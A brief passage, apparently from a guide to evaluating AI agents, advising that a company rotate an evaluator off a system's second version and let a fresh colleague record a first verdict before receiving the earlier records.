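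By the time the company plans a second version, the evaluator knows the builders and has approved their work. An equally experienced colleague should take over, and the first evaluator should move to another team's agent. To limit the loss of knowledge, she can hand over her records and explain the system's weak points, but only after the colleague has recorded a first verdict.
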